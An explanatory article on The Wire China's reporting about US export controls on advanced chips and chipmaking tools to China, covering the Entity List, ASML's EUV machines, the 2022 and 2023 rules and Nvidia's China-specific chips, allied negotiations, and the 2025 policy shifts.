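# The Wire China, David Barboza's magazine, on US chip export controls against China

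## The magazine, its first chip stories and the making of the October 2022 rules

The Wire China is a weekly online magazine about Chinese business and its dealings with the rest of the world. David Barboza, a former Shanghai correspondent of The New York Times, founded it, and the first issue came out in April 2020. The magazine has covered US export controls against China almost from the start. Export controls forbid companies to sell listed products abroad, or to sell to certain buyers, without a government licence. Since 2019 the US government has used them to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

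A typical issue, according to The Wire China's *About Us* page, has a cover story of about 3,000 words, a news analysis, an interview, opinion columns and a data feature called "The Big Picture". Most of it is for subscribers only. Reporters should ideally conduct at least 25 interviews for a cover story, and the magazine's stated policy is to "shy away from the use of anonymous sources". Its parent company, The Wire Digital, also runs WireScreen, a database of Chinese companies and their owners. The parent company has a commercial interest in export controls, because exporters that must check whether a Chinese customer is under US restrictions are likely buyers of that data.

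The magazine's interest in documents comes from Barboza's earlier work. In 2011 he requested company files from Chinese government offices and found records that tied relatives of Wen Jiabao, then prime minister, to more than $2.7 billion in assets. Barboza recalled in Nieman Reports' *The State of Journalism in China* that making sense of the family's shell companies took over a year. The resulting articles won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting.

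Other people write the magazine's chip stories. Tim De Chant, a journalist who lectures on science writing at MIT, wrote the 2021 cover story on Dutch chipmaking machines. Eliot Chen's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022) explained the industry's vocabulary to outsiders a month before the most important controls appeared. Chen and Noah Berman, a staff writer who came from the Council on Foreign Relations, later wrote *Walling Off China* (2025), a history of the controls. Berman also interviewed the official who had run the controls under President Biden, in *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026).

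### Chips, licences and lists

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Both jobs consist largely of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities, and an AI chip performs many of these operations at once. Developers link thousands of chips together to train the largest models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips, including the A100 and the H100. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Several governments therefore have some say over whether a finished chip reaches China.

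The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for US export controls. It can require a licence to ship a product to a given country, or it can restrict sales to particular buyers by putting them on its Entity List. The list dates from 1997 and was originally meant to keep American goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In The Wire China's explainer of May 2020, Emma Bingham and Kara Greenberg counted close to 1,300 entries, almost half of them in Russia or China, and traced how the grounds for listing had widened. BIS listed the telecoms company ZTE in 2016 for exports to Iran and North Korea. It listed Huawei, a much larger maker of telecoms equipment, in May 2019 over violations of Iran sanctions, and that October it added 28 entities for their part in abuses against Uighurs. For most names on the list, BIS applies a "presumption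 of denial", which means an American supplier may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal.

Barboza (2020) wrote about this list in *China and the U.S. Entity List*, pointing out that BIS usually names individual units of a Chinese group rather than the whole group. His example was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company with 150,000 employees and long ties to the Chinese military. At least 34 of its institutes and subsidiaries were on the list, but WireScreen's records showed more than 330 other affiliates that were not, and American firms could legally sell to all of them. Some of the listed institutes had set up their own companies, which apparently could buy goods that the institutes could not. William Reinsch, a former Commerce official, called enforcement "a cat and mouse game". Barboza found no evidence that CETC had evaded the controls,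 but his argument did not depend on evasion, because a group built this way can import through an unlisted affiliate without breaking any rule.

Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap with its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed entities hold at least 50 percent. WireScreen (2025) announced that the rule reached more than 20,000 Chinese entities, and Barboza, its chief executive, said the finding showed "how deeply interconnected China's corporate ecosystem is". The figure calls for some caution because it includes closed companies, only about a third of the listed companies had an active majority-owned subsidiary, and WireScreen sells the ownership data that such a rule obliges exporters to obtain. According to LexBlog,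 BIS suspended the rule for a year that November as a result of trade negotiations with China.

Estevez had considered the same idea while in office and decided against it. He told The Wire China that some affiliates are harmless, and that a ban on selling to them costs American and allied firms revenue without improving security. He preferred that BIS do its own research and list the companies it distrusted. The disagreement is mainly about whether a small agency can list companies as fast as corporate groups reorganise. Barboza has made no known statement on the October 2022 chip rules, and the opinions in the magazine's chip stories belong to the people who express them.

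Huawei's case exposed a different weakness. The 2019 listing covered exports from the United States, but Huawei could still buy advanced chips from factories in Taiwan or South Korea, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. American firms also obtained some licences to sell Huawei simpler chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told Berman and Chen that the first round was "a humbling experience" for the Trump administration. Suppliers reasoned that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports, so they kept selling to Huawei.

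In 2020 the administration answered with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with American machines and software thus come under US law, even if they never pass through the United States. The Commerce Department could now stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. America's strong position in a few chipmaking tools had given it power over factories it did not own, and the people who later designed the 2022 rules built on that power.

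### "The Chip Choke Point"

The most valuable of those tools was made by ASML, a Dutch company. *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021), a cover story of 7 February 2021, describes how the US government kept one ASML machine from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, which had ordered it in 2018 for about $120 million.

The machine does lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Manufacturers coat a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, with a chemical that reacts to light. A scanner projects a pattern onto it, the light hardens or softens the coating, and a wash removes the soft parts. Engineers then etch channels into the bare silicon, lay down metal, or add another compound to change its electrical properties. A complex chip goes through some of these steps dozens of times, and the process can take months. The wavelength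 of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Vivek Bakshi, a consultant on the technology, compared this to calligraphy, where smaller letters call for a finer pen.

ASML's machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Air absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum, and no lens is transparent enough to focus it, so the machine uses mirrors. Generating enough of the light was the hardest part. The machine melts tin and drops it, in beads almost too small to see, into a vacuum chamber where very fast cameras track each bead. One laser pulse flattens the bead, and a second turns it into glowing plasma that emits EUV light. The cycle repeats 50,000 times a second. Eleven mirrors, one of which carries the pattern of the chip, then guide the light to the wafer. Each mirror has more than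 100 layers of silicon and molybdenum, polished to a precision measured in atoms. The machine lets a manufacturer fit up to 230 million transistors on a square millimetre.

ASML was a latecomer to the technology. Researchers in Japan and the United States began work on it in the 1980s, when Nikon and Canon led the lithography business. ASML still held only 12 percent of the market in 1993. It committed to the technology once it could afford the research, at about the time some of its bigger rivals were giving up after repeated setbacks. Its main customers, Samsung, TSMC and Intel, bought stakes in the company in 2012 to fund the work because they saw no other way to keep shrinking their chips. The first production machines shipped in 2017, after development that took more than twenty years and cost about 10 billion euros.

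The engineers and analysts De Chant interviewed thought money alone would not reproduce the result. The machine has over 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, and John Lee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that many of the suppliers are themselves monopolists. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. Even TSMC and Samsung, which bought the finished product, needed years of trial and error before they could use it in production.

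American officials began lobbying the Dutch government almost as soon as SMIC placed its order. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, travelled to The Hague for a summit on entrepreneurship and used the visit to press for a halt to the sale. A few weeks later the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, came to Washington, where Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, gave him an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. The Americans also sought assurances from Japan that its companies would not sell China a next-generation machine of their own. By November 2019 news had emerged that the Dutch government had not renewed ASML's export licence. The order remained in place, "pending later notice".

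De Chant's only source for Pompeo's part is an unnamed former senior official. The outcome is much better documented. ASML told the magazine that it could not ship EUV machines to China while the Dutch government was still considering the licence, and Estevez later said on the record that the policy he continued began when the Trump administration stopped EUV sales. James Lewis of CSIS thought that the Dutch, "left to their own devices", would have allowed the sale.

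The refusal cost ASML little. It shipped 31 EUV machines to other customers in 2020, had orders for at least 42 more, and earned 18 percent of its revenue from selling older equipment in China, up from 12 percent the year before. SMIC was left with those older machines. They can also print fine features if the manufacturer splits the pattern over several masks and prints them in turn, but each extra mask adds time and cost, and a slight misalignment can ruin the wafer. The article's sources expected this method to produce some working chips, but too few per wafer to be commercially viable. De Chant concluded that China was unlikely to make advanced chips "anytime soon". That conclusion depended on SMIC having to recover its costs, but a government that wants the chips for strategic reasons can choose to cover the losses.

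In October 2020 SMIC confirmed that the Commerce Department had written to some of its American suppliers to say that sales to it faced additional restrictions (Caixin Global, *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads*, 2020). On 18 December BIS announced sanctions against SMIC and 76 other entities (Ward, Townsend and Lo, *U.S. Government Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities*, 2021). The US government feared that SMIC's chips would end up in weapons, but the company denied any ties to the Chinese military. On 20 December The Wire China's newsletter, *SMIC on the Naughty List* (2020), presented a cover story on the company.

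### How the October 2022 rules came about

These measures each targeted a single company or machine. The Biden administration then wrote rules for all of China, and *Walling Off China* is the magazine's account of how that happened. Berman and Chen spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Many would talk only anonymously, some for fear of reprisals, so the article relies on the kind of source the magazine says it avoids. It appeared in September 2025, three years after the rules, and much of it draws on the memories of people who had designed the policy and were now watching a new administration bargain with parts of it. They had reason to remember their plan as sound. Other records confirm the listings, the dates and the text of the rules, but the officials' recollections are the only evidence of what Biden told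 his staff.

The idea took shape outside the White House. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, studied how AI could serve national security. Chris McGuire, who led its research, recalled the realization that the chip supply chain had a choke point and that the Trump administration's measures had shown the government could legally use it. In 2021, the commission recommended export controls on China in a report of about 750 pages. The scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank led by Jason Matheny. The reports urged the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking machines.

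The reasoning behind the controls was that training a leading AI model takes a very large amount of compute, the total processing power available to a developer. That much compute requires advanced chips, which are made with machines that only a few companies produce, all of them in the United States or allied countries. A government that controls the machines and the chips can therefore slow a rival's AI without restricting software or research, which are far harder to stop at a border. The argument fails if Chinese firms learn to build the machines or to train good models with much less compute.

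In 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire, who had written the proposals, joined the Biden administration, in the National Security Council or the White House science office. They had instructions from as early as the transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. They then extended the plan to AI chips and added the foreign direct product rule, so that companies in other countries could not sell China what American companies no longer could. Former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect, who brought the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State into line. The team used existing law, and a former Commerce official said they "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

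The plan influenced US policy toward Russia before it was applied to China. As Russian troops gathered on the Ukrainian border at the end of 2021, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States would not do to Russia what it was preparing to do to China, according to two people who knew of the exchange. The sanctions that followed the invasion in February 2022 used the foreign direct product rule.

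Former officials remember Biden asking for a scalpel on the export controls, and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a short list of technologies. On economic and technological competition with China in general, four people recalled a blunter order from Biden: "Go for the jugular." The official purpose of the controls was military. Estevez, who had spent a long career in the Defense Department, said in the 2026 interview that AI would drive future military operations and that access to the best chips was comparable to having better radar. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan of 2025, told Berman and Chen that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about ordinary business uses of AI. Both can be partly right, because armies and companies can use the same chips, and any rule strict enough to keep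 the Chinese army from training large models also keeps Chinese companies from doing so.

Estevez also described a checklist that BIS worked through before a major control: what officials wanted to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies, and how the other side might retaliate. In 2022 the question about allies delayed the controls. Biden had approved them by early that year, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own toolmakers to protect, moved slowly. Meanwhile Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

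On 2 August 2022 US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told Berman and Chen that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, though they were not a direct response to it. That is plausible, since work on the controls was already well under way. Later in August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The news became public on 1 September and caused some weeks of confusion because it was only a fragment of the policy, as Allen wrote in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Sullivan hinted at the broader policy in a speech on 16 September, saying that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors and that the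 United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

BIS published the full policy on 7 October 2022. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, identifies it as an interim final rule. Exporters needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule defined those chips by numerical performance limits, which BIS had to revise a year later. The controls also covered the equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* also lists American chip-design software as a target, so that Chinese firms could not simply design their own substitutes. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, adds that the rules cut China's chip industry off from American specialists and from components for chipmaking tools.

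A countrywide rule avoids the problem Barboza described in 2020, because for the products it covers, it no longer matters which unit of a Chinese group is on a list, at least for deliveries inside China. It also puts far more trade at stake. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told Berman and Chen that one of the biggest surprises was that America would sell China no AI chips at all, which he called "a strangling". Their article also quotes an unnamed observer who called the rules a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The same words open Allen's CSIS paper, and the article names Allen elsewhere, so somewhat fewer people are behind this history than it seems.

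When the rules came out, neither Japan nor the Netherlands had agreed to match them. Estevez said that month that the United States was willing to "go this alone as a down payment" while the talks continued. American toolmakers lost sales in China that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make. The two governments agreed in January 2023 to adopt controls of their own, but their companies could keep selling the affected tools until those controls took effect later that year.

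## Allies, loopholes and tighter rules, October 2022 to January 2025

### Bringing in Japan and the Netherlands

In November 2022, The Wire China reported in *Stuck in the Middle with ASML* that the company expected the new American rules to have only a "fairly limited" impact on it. ASML had no EUV sales in China to lose, and it could still sell its older DUV machines there. According to a passage of the article on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Washington was trying on its own to slow China's progress without alienating the Netherlands, which in practice meant letting China continue with less advanced chips. Emily Kilcrease, a CNAS fellow and former US trade official, told the magazine that the rules were not meant as a knockout blow to the Chinese chip industry. But she added that Washington now wanted to stop China from advancing at all, which was hard to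 do while ASML kept selling DUV machines there.

The United States had taken a considerable risk by acting alone. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could before controls arrived, and because American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies for sacrifices they refused to make themselves. CSIS thought that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of the fields American toolmakers dominated, because new products would cost billions to develop and win only a small share of the market. A large Chinese market without American competitors could make the investment worthwhile. The three biggest American toolmakers,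 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, were already complaining to Congress that the rules weakened them against foreign rivals.

The talks sped up after the rules came out. According to The Wire China's history of the controls, Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in January 2023 at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them a piece of white fabric with three arrows stitched together, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month, both governments had agreed to join the controls.

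The American, Dutch and Japanese governments did not publish the terms, probably to give China less reason to retaliate, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal". CSIS inferred many of the terms from the American rules. The industry names generations of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and the American controls on making processors applied at 16 nanometres and below. SMIC's 14-nanometre factories could therefore buy almost no American equipment, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy everything except tools used only for advanced chips. To match these controls, the Dutch and Japanese would have to withhold EUV machines and probably also the best DUV machines, known as immersion scanners, which shine light through a film of water to print finer lines. They would also have to stop their companies from selling China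 substitutes for the American tools. People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that the understanding covered substitute tools and advanced lithography.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, became more involved after her Dutch and Japanese counterparts took over their countries' side of the negotiations. She said in December 2024 that she had to make "damn sure" China could not simply buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. A single anonymous source familiar with the negotiations told Berman and Chen that she was ready to pressure and threaten allies to get more out of them. The Dutch and Japanese ministries declined to comment. The three governments still disagreed over which Chinese companies to cut off, which tools to cover, and whether their citizens could service machines already in China, and the American rules were stricter on every point. Both allies later tightened their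 controls, though by less than Washington wanted.

Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told the magazine that Japan joined the controls mainly to keep China from developing AI for military use, but he thought it obvious that Japan was also following the United States. China was a "golden market", and the government decided that it could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with Washington. If he is right, the Dutch and Japanese concessions were limited because governments that join partly to avoid a conflict have little reason to do more than is needed to avoid it.

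### The A100, the A800 and the H20

Nvidia, meanwhile, had found a gap in the rules on chips. The 2022 test had two parts, and a chip fell under the control only if it met both. The first part, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting all the data a chip can exchange with other chips apart from its working memory. The second was a score of at least 4,800 for processing power, which later rules call total processing performance:

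total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip can usually do more operations when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of operation on the same scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip has several scores, the highest counts. Manufacturers also advertise a faster speed for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros, but BIS excluded that speed from the test.

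Nvidia (2021) listed the A100 at 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 624 by 8 gives a score of 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. The 16-bit figure, 312 trillion, gives the same score when multiplied by 16. The A100's links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. The chip met both parts of the test, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence. Gregory Allen told The Wire China in a December 2023 interview that the limits matched the best technology of about early 2020 and so froze chip sales to China at that level.

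Nvidia then made the A800 for China. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for server sellers, gives it the same 624 trillion operations as the A100 and lists link speed as the only difference, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version also lists 400. The A800's connection to the rest of the server adds 64 gigabytes per second, but the total of 464 is still well under the limit. Its processing score was too high, but its links were too slow to meet the first part of the test, so Nvidia could sell it freely. The H800, a version of the newer H100, also had links of 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

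The test included link speed because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. But engineers can reduce the idle time by arranging the work so that less data has to move, and Allen thought the slower links had not hindered Chinese developers very much. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. Officials had argued for months over where to set the new limit. One person told Berman and Chen that the Commerce Department, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the other three agencies involved refused. Nvidia had little influence on the result. A former senior Commerce official recalled that the company "wanted no line to be drawn." The official thought Nvidia might have done better by arguing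 about where the line should go.

The new test combined a chip's total processing performance with its performance density, which is the same score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, the stricter category covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800, and any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The second category covered chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Allen called the first category a "black zone" of prohibition and the second a "gray zone", in which the Commerce Department could review a proposed sale and decide whether to block it.

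The A800's score of 4,992 now put it in the stricter category regardless of its link speed. Lenovo had withdrawn it from sale by 26 October, three weeks before the rule took effect. In November Nvidia announced the H20, a new chip for China. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* listed it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, which is 32 points below the second category's limit of 2,400. A chip with that score could still fall into the second category if its density reached 3.2, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) put the H20's density at 2.9. Nvidia had kept the H100's large silicon chip and switched off much of its circuitry, which lowered the score without reducing the area. The following table applies both tests to a sale to China.

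| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed | 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Allen told Chen that the H20 had the best performance possible in the gray zone, and that the government could therefore still block its sale. According to the published figures, however, the chip was just below that zone. A Trump administration official later called it "previously uncontrolled", which is consistent with the figures. The Commerce Department had no case-by-case power over ordinary sales of the chip until it introduced a separate licence requirement in 2025.

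Allen's claim that the H20 was worse than the H800 is better supported, at least for training, where raw processing power matters most. But when a chip runs a finished model, it has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. The October 2023 test did not measure memory and no longer measured links between chips, so Nvidia could make both fast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists 96 gigabytes of memory and links of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the A800's. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* puts one of Nvidia's new chips for China at over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. This was almost certainly the H20, because the other two have much slower memory.

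The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. Raimondo supported this extension. Sellers to most of the added countries could expect approval, unless the buyer's parent company was in China or another country under an arms embargo. In response to companies that had asked for more time to adapt to new rules, BIS argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. Chinese buyers of AI chips had in effect been given about a year to stock up, because they could buy the A800 and H800.

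### Allen's case against half-measures

In the same interview Allen criticised the chipmaking part of the policy. The 2022 rules affected only about one percent of the world's chip sales, he said, but they broke with decades of policy. Earlier controls had tried to slow China's progress, while the new rules were meant to reduce what its factories could already do, by cutting off spare parts and maintenance for machines that Chinese companies had bought legally. The main test was SMIC, which had made 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 with equipment that was all in place before the October rules. The rules were based on the assumption that without parts and service from American suppliers, SMIC would have to close its advanced production or cut it drastically.

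While Raimondo was visiting China in the late summer of 2023, Huawei brought out the Mate 60, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Allen took the timing as a deliberate insult to her that Huawei would not have risked without the Chinese government's backing. He was more concerned that SMIC had kept its factory running and even improved its technology. Only weeks before the interview, Estevez had said he still expected the lack of parts to take effect. Allen thought this could happen only if more countries joined in, above all South Korea, an important source of parts. Governments would also have to watch distributors much more closely, because small components are much harder to trace to a factory than huge machines.

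The phone proved that SMIC could make such chips, but it did not show how many of them worked or what they cost. De Chant's sources could still have been right that the method would be unprofitable, but the phone undermined the hope that the cost would stop SMIC.

Allen argued that the United States had two reasonable options. It could sell China almost everything and let American firms spend the profits on staying ahead, or sell it almost nothing, so that Chinese firms would lack the tools they needed to do without American suppliers. He could not defend telling China that America meant to hold it back while still selling it the means to avoid that. He called this "the worst of all possible worlds", because it gives China every reason to replace American technology without preventing it from doing so. He thought the original October 2022 controls had this effect, as did much of what the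 first Trump administration had done.

Allen's own evidence complicates his argument. Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory, had 800 employees working full time on removing American suppliers in 2019, three years before the October rules. Allen cited this to show that the Trump administration deserved much of the blame. It also means that the new controls can have added only a limited amount to China's motivation, and that going back to selling almost everything might not have reduced it. A partial control is also possible, and may be worthwhile if it delays a rival for several years and its drawbacks are acceptable, even if the rival eventually catches up. Allen's objection is strongest when sellers supply tools that shorten the delay, as toolmakers did when they sold machines that could make both old and advanced chips.

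Chen asked whether the Commerce Department had been too generous with licences. Allen expected the department to reply that blocking an American machine achieved little if a foreign company could sell China a similar one, and that it had been waiting for the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands before applying more pressure. He accepted that officials might also have written rules with loopholes and granted licences too freely, but he doubted that stricter licensing by the United States alone would have achieved its goals. The October 2023 update closed one gap in lithography with a new standard for American content, which effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion scanners. The change would not stop SMIC's existing 7-nanometre production but would make it harder to expand.

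Chinese companies had prepared for such restrictions. Toolmakers told Allen they called their Chinese orders "non-market demand" because the customers bought machines before they had any plan to make money with them. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had enough A800s and H800s for several years. Allen concluded that American firms had already received part of the revenue they expected to lose, and that their Chinese sales would have fallen later even if the government had lifted every restriction.

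Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, according to The Wire China, but China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because the total grew more than fourfold. Nvidia's Chinese business therefore grew despite the controls, though they may well have kept it from growing as fast as the rest of the company. The figures do not show how much Nvidia lost to the controls, because some of the chips it did not sell in China probably went to customers waiting elsewhere, and some of the chips it did sell there were stockpiled.

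### Memory, tools and the diffusion rule

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office, his administration restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the component that had made the H20 so useful. This memory consists of stacked chips that feed data quickly to a processor, which can otherwise spend much of its time idle. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that it accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. The rules of 2022 and 2023 had put no countrywide limit on it, so for two years Huawei could still buy memory for its own Ascend chips, mostly from Samsung, while it was barred from buying Nvidia's best processors.

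The new limit was again a ratio, the memory's bandwidth divided by its area. Exporters needed a licence to sell memory above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to China, and could expect a refusal. The rule allowed sales of HBM2, a generation from 2016, if the buyer did not use it for AI, but blocked anything newer. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply. The Korean firms use American machines in their factories, so their memory also fell under US export controls through the foreign direct product rule.

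BIS also restricted more of the tools for making this memory, as well as equipment that helps factories print advanced chips with DUV machines, which is how SMIC made its 7-nanometre processors. It greatly expanded the foreign direct product rule, so that a chipmaking machine could fall under American control if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS pointed out that this could in theory cover every chipmaking machine in the world, including one built in China with only Chinese chips. BIS did not expect to enforce the rule against Chinese firms in China. It was targeting companies in allied countries, which had more to lose by defying the United States.

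Japan and the Netherlands got an exemption for machines that their companies exported from home, in return for equivalent controls. The American rule could still apply if ASML or Tokyo Electron shipped from a third country. ASML had threatened early in 2024 to move out of the Netherlands, and the new rule gave it one less reason to leave. South Korea had no equivalent controls and got no exemption. American officials described this to CSIS as an incentive for South Korea to join the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In the same package, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List.

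These measures did little to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through other countries. As worries grew in Washington about the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, officials rushed out one more rule, the AI diffusion rule of 15 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it divided the world into three groups. Buyers in the first group, the United States and 18 close partners, needed no licence. Most other countries were in the second group. Their data centres could apply for advance approval and would normally receive it, but the rule capped the total computing power that each company could place in each country. China, Russia and North Korea were in the third group, where exporters could expect a refusal. The rule also limited Chinese access to chips through cloud services and to the weights of the most advanced closed American models. Weights are the numbers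 a model learns in training, and running a copy of the model requires them.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told Berman and Chen that the more American chips there are abroad, the more are likely to reach China, but that if the United States holds back too many, Chinese companies may supply those markets instead. This trade-off mattered most in the middle group, where Nvidia had the most to lose. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" and accused the administration, then in its last days, of undermining American leadership. BIS had defended its earlier haste by arguing that advance notice would let Chinese buyers stock up. That argument was weaker for a rule that mainly governed sales to countries other than China, where the companies affected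 were also the customers Washington wanted to keep. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025.

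## Controls as a bargaining tool, 2025 and 2026

The diffusion rule lasted about four months. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, demanded its repeal in a post on X in May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced the repeal five days later. Sacks agreed that the government should keep smugglers from getting advanced chips into China, but he objected that the rule also obstructed legitimate sales to other countries. He wanted to allow those sales wherever partners accepted reasonable security conditions.

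In its AI plan of July 2025, the new administration kept the existing controls and proposed more, on components for chipmaking machines. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that month that the most powerful chips still had to stay out of China. Gregory Allen had predicted in 2023 that Republicans would not loosen the controls, and official policy still matched his prediction. But according to The Wire China's history of the controls, officials had begun to treat them as something to trade.

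### Rare earths and a 15 percent cut

In May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, the administration retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software to China. Washington lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some shipments. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told the magazine that China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage and that Washington had always denied it. The software deal made that denial harder to believe. This could matter to the Dutch and Japanese governments, which had given up sales partly on the argument that the controls were about security.

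The second deal concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to score just under the 2023 limits. In 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, then reversed the ban in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. A month later, officials had still not written the arrangement into a rule. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said BIS had already licensed sales to some Chinese customers, which would let Nvidia ship some chips without paying the 15 percent.

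One Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, thought the deal looked worse than it was, because the government now required a licence for the H20, which the Biden administration had left uncontrolled. That is true, and the Biden officials' reply that they would eventually have banned the chip is weak, since they had more than a year to do it. But a licence requirement restricts sales only if officials are prepared to refuse licences, and the president had already announced that these sales could go ahead.

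The administration was stricter about chipmaking equipment. On 29 August it issued a rule that would make Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix apply for individual licences to send equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries, and it placed a similar restriction on TSMC.

### Who made the decisions

Several people who had worked in the Trump administration told Berman and Chen that promised measures had stalled mainly because the experts had left. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official said. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. He had appointed Feith only months earlier. The administration later closed the whole directorate, which had played a large part in designing the Biden controls, and replaced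 it with a supply-chain security team. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licence applications, through resignations and cuts made by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office.

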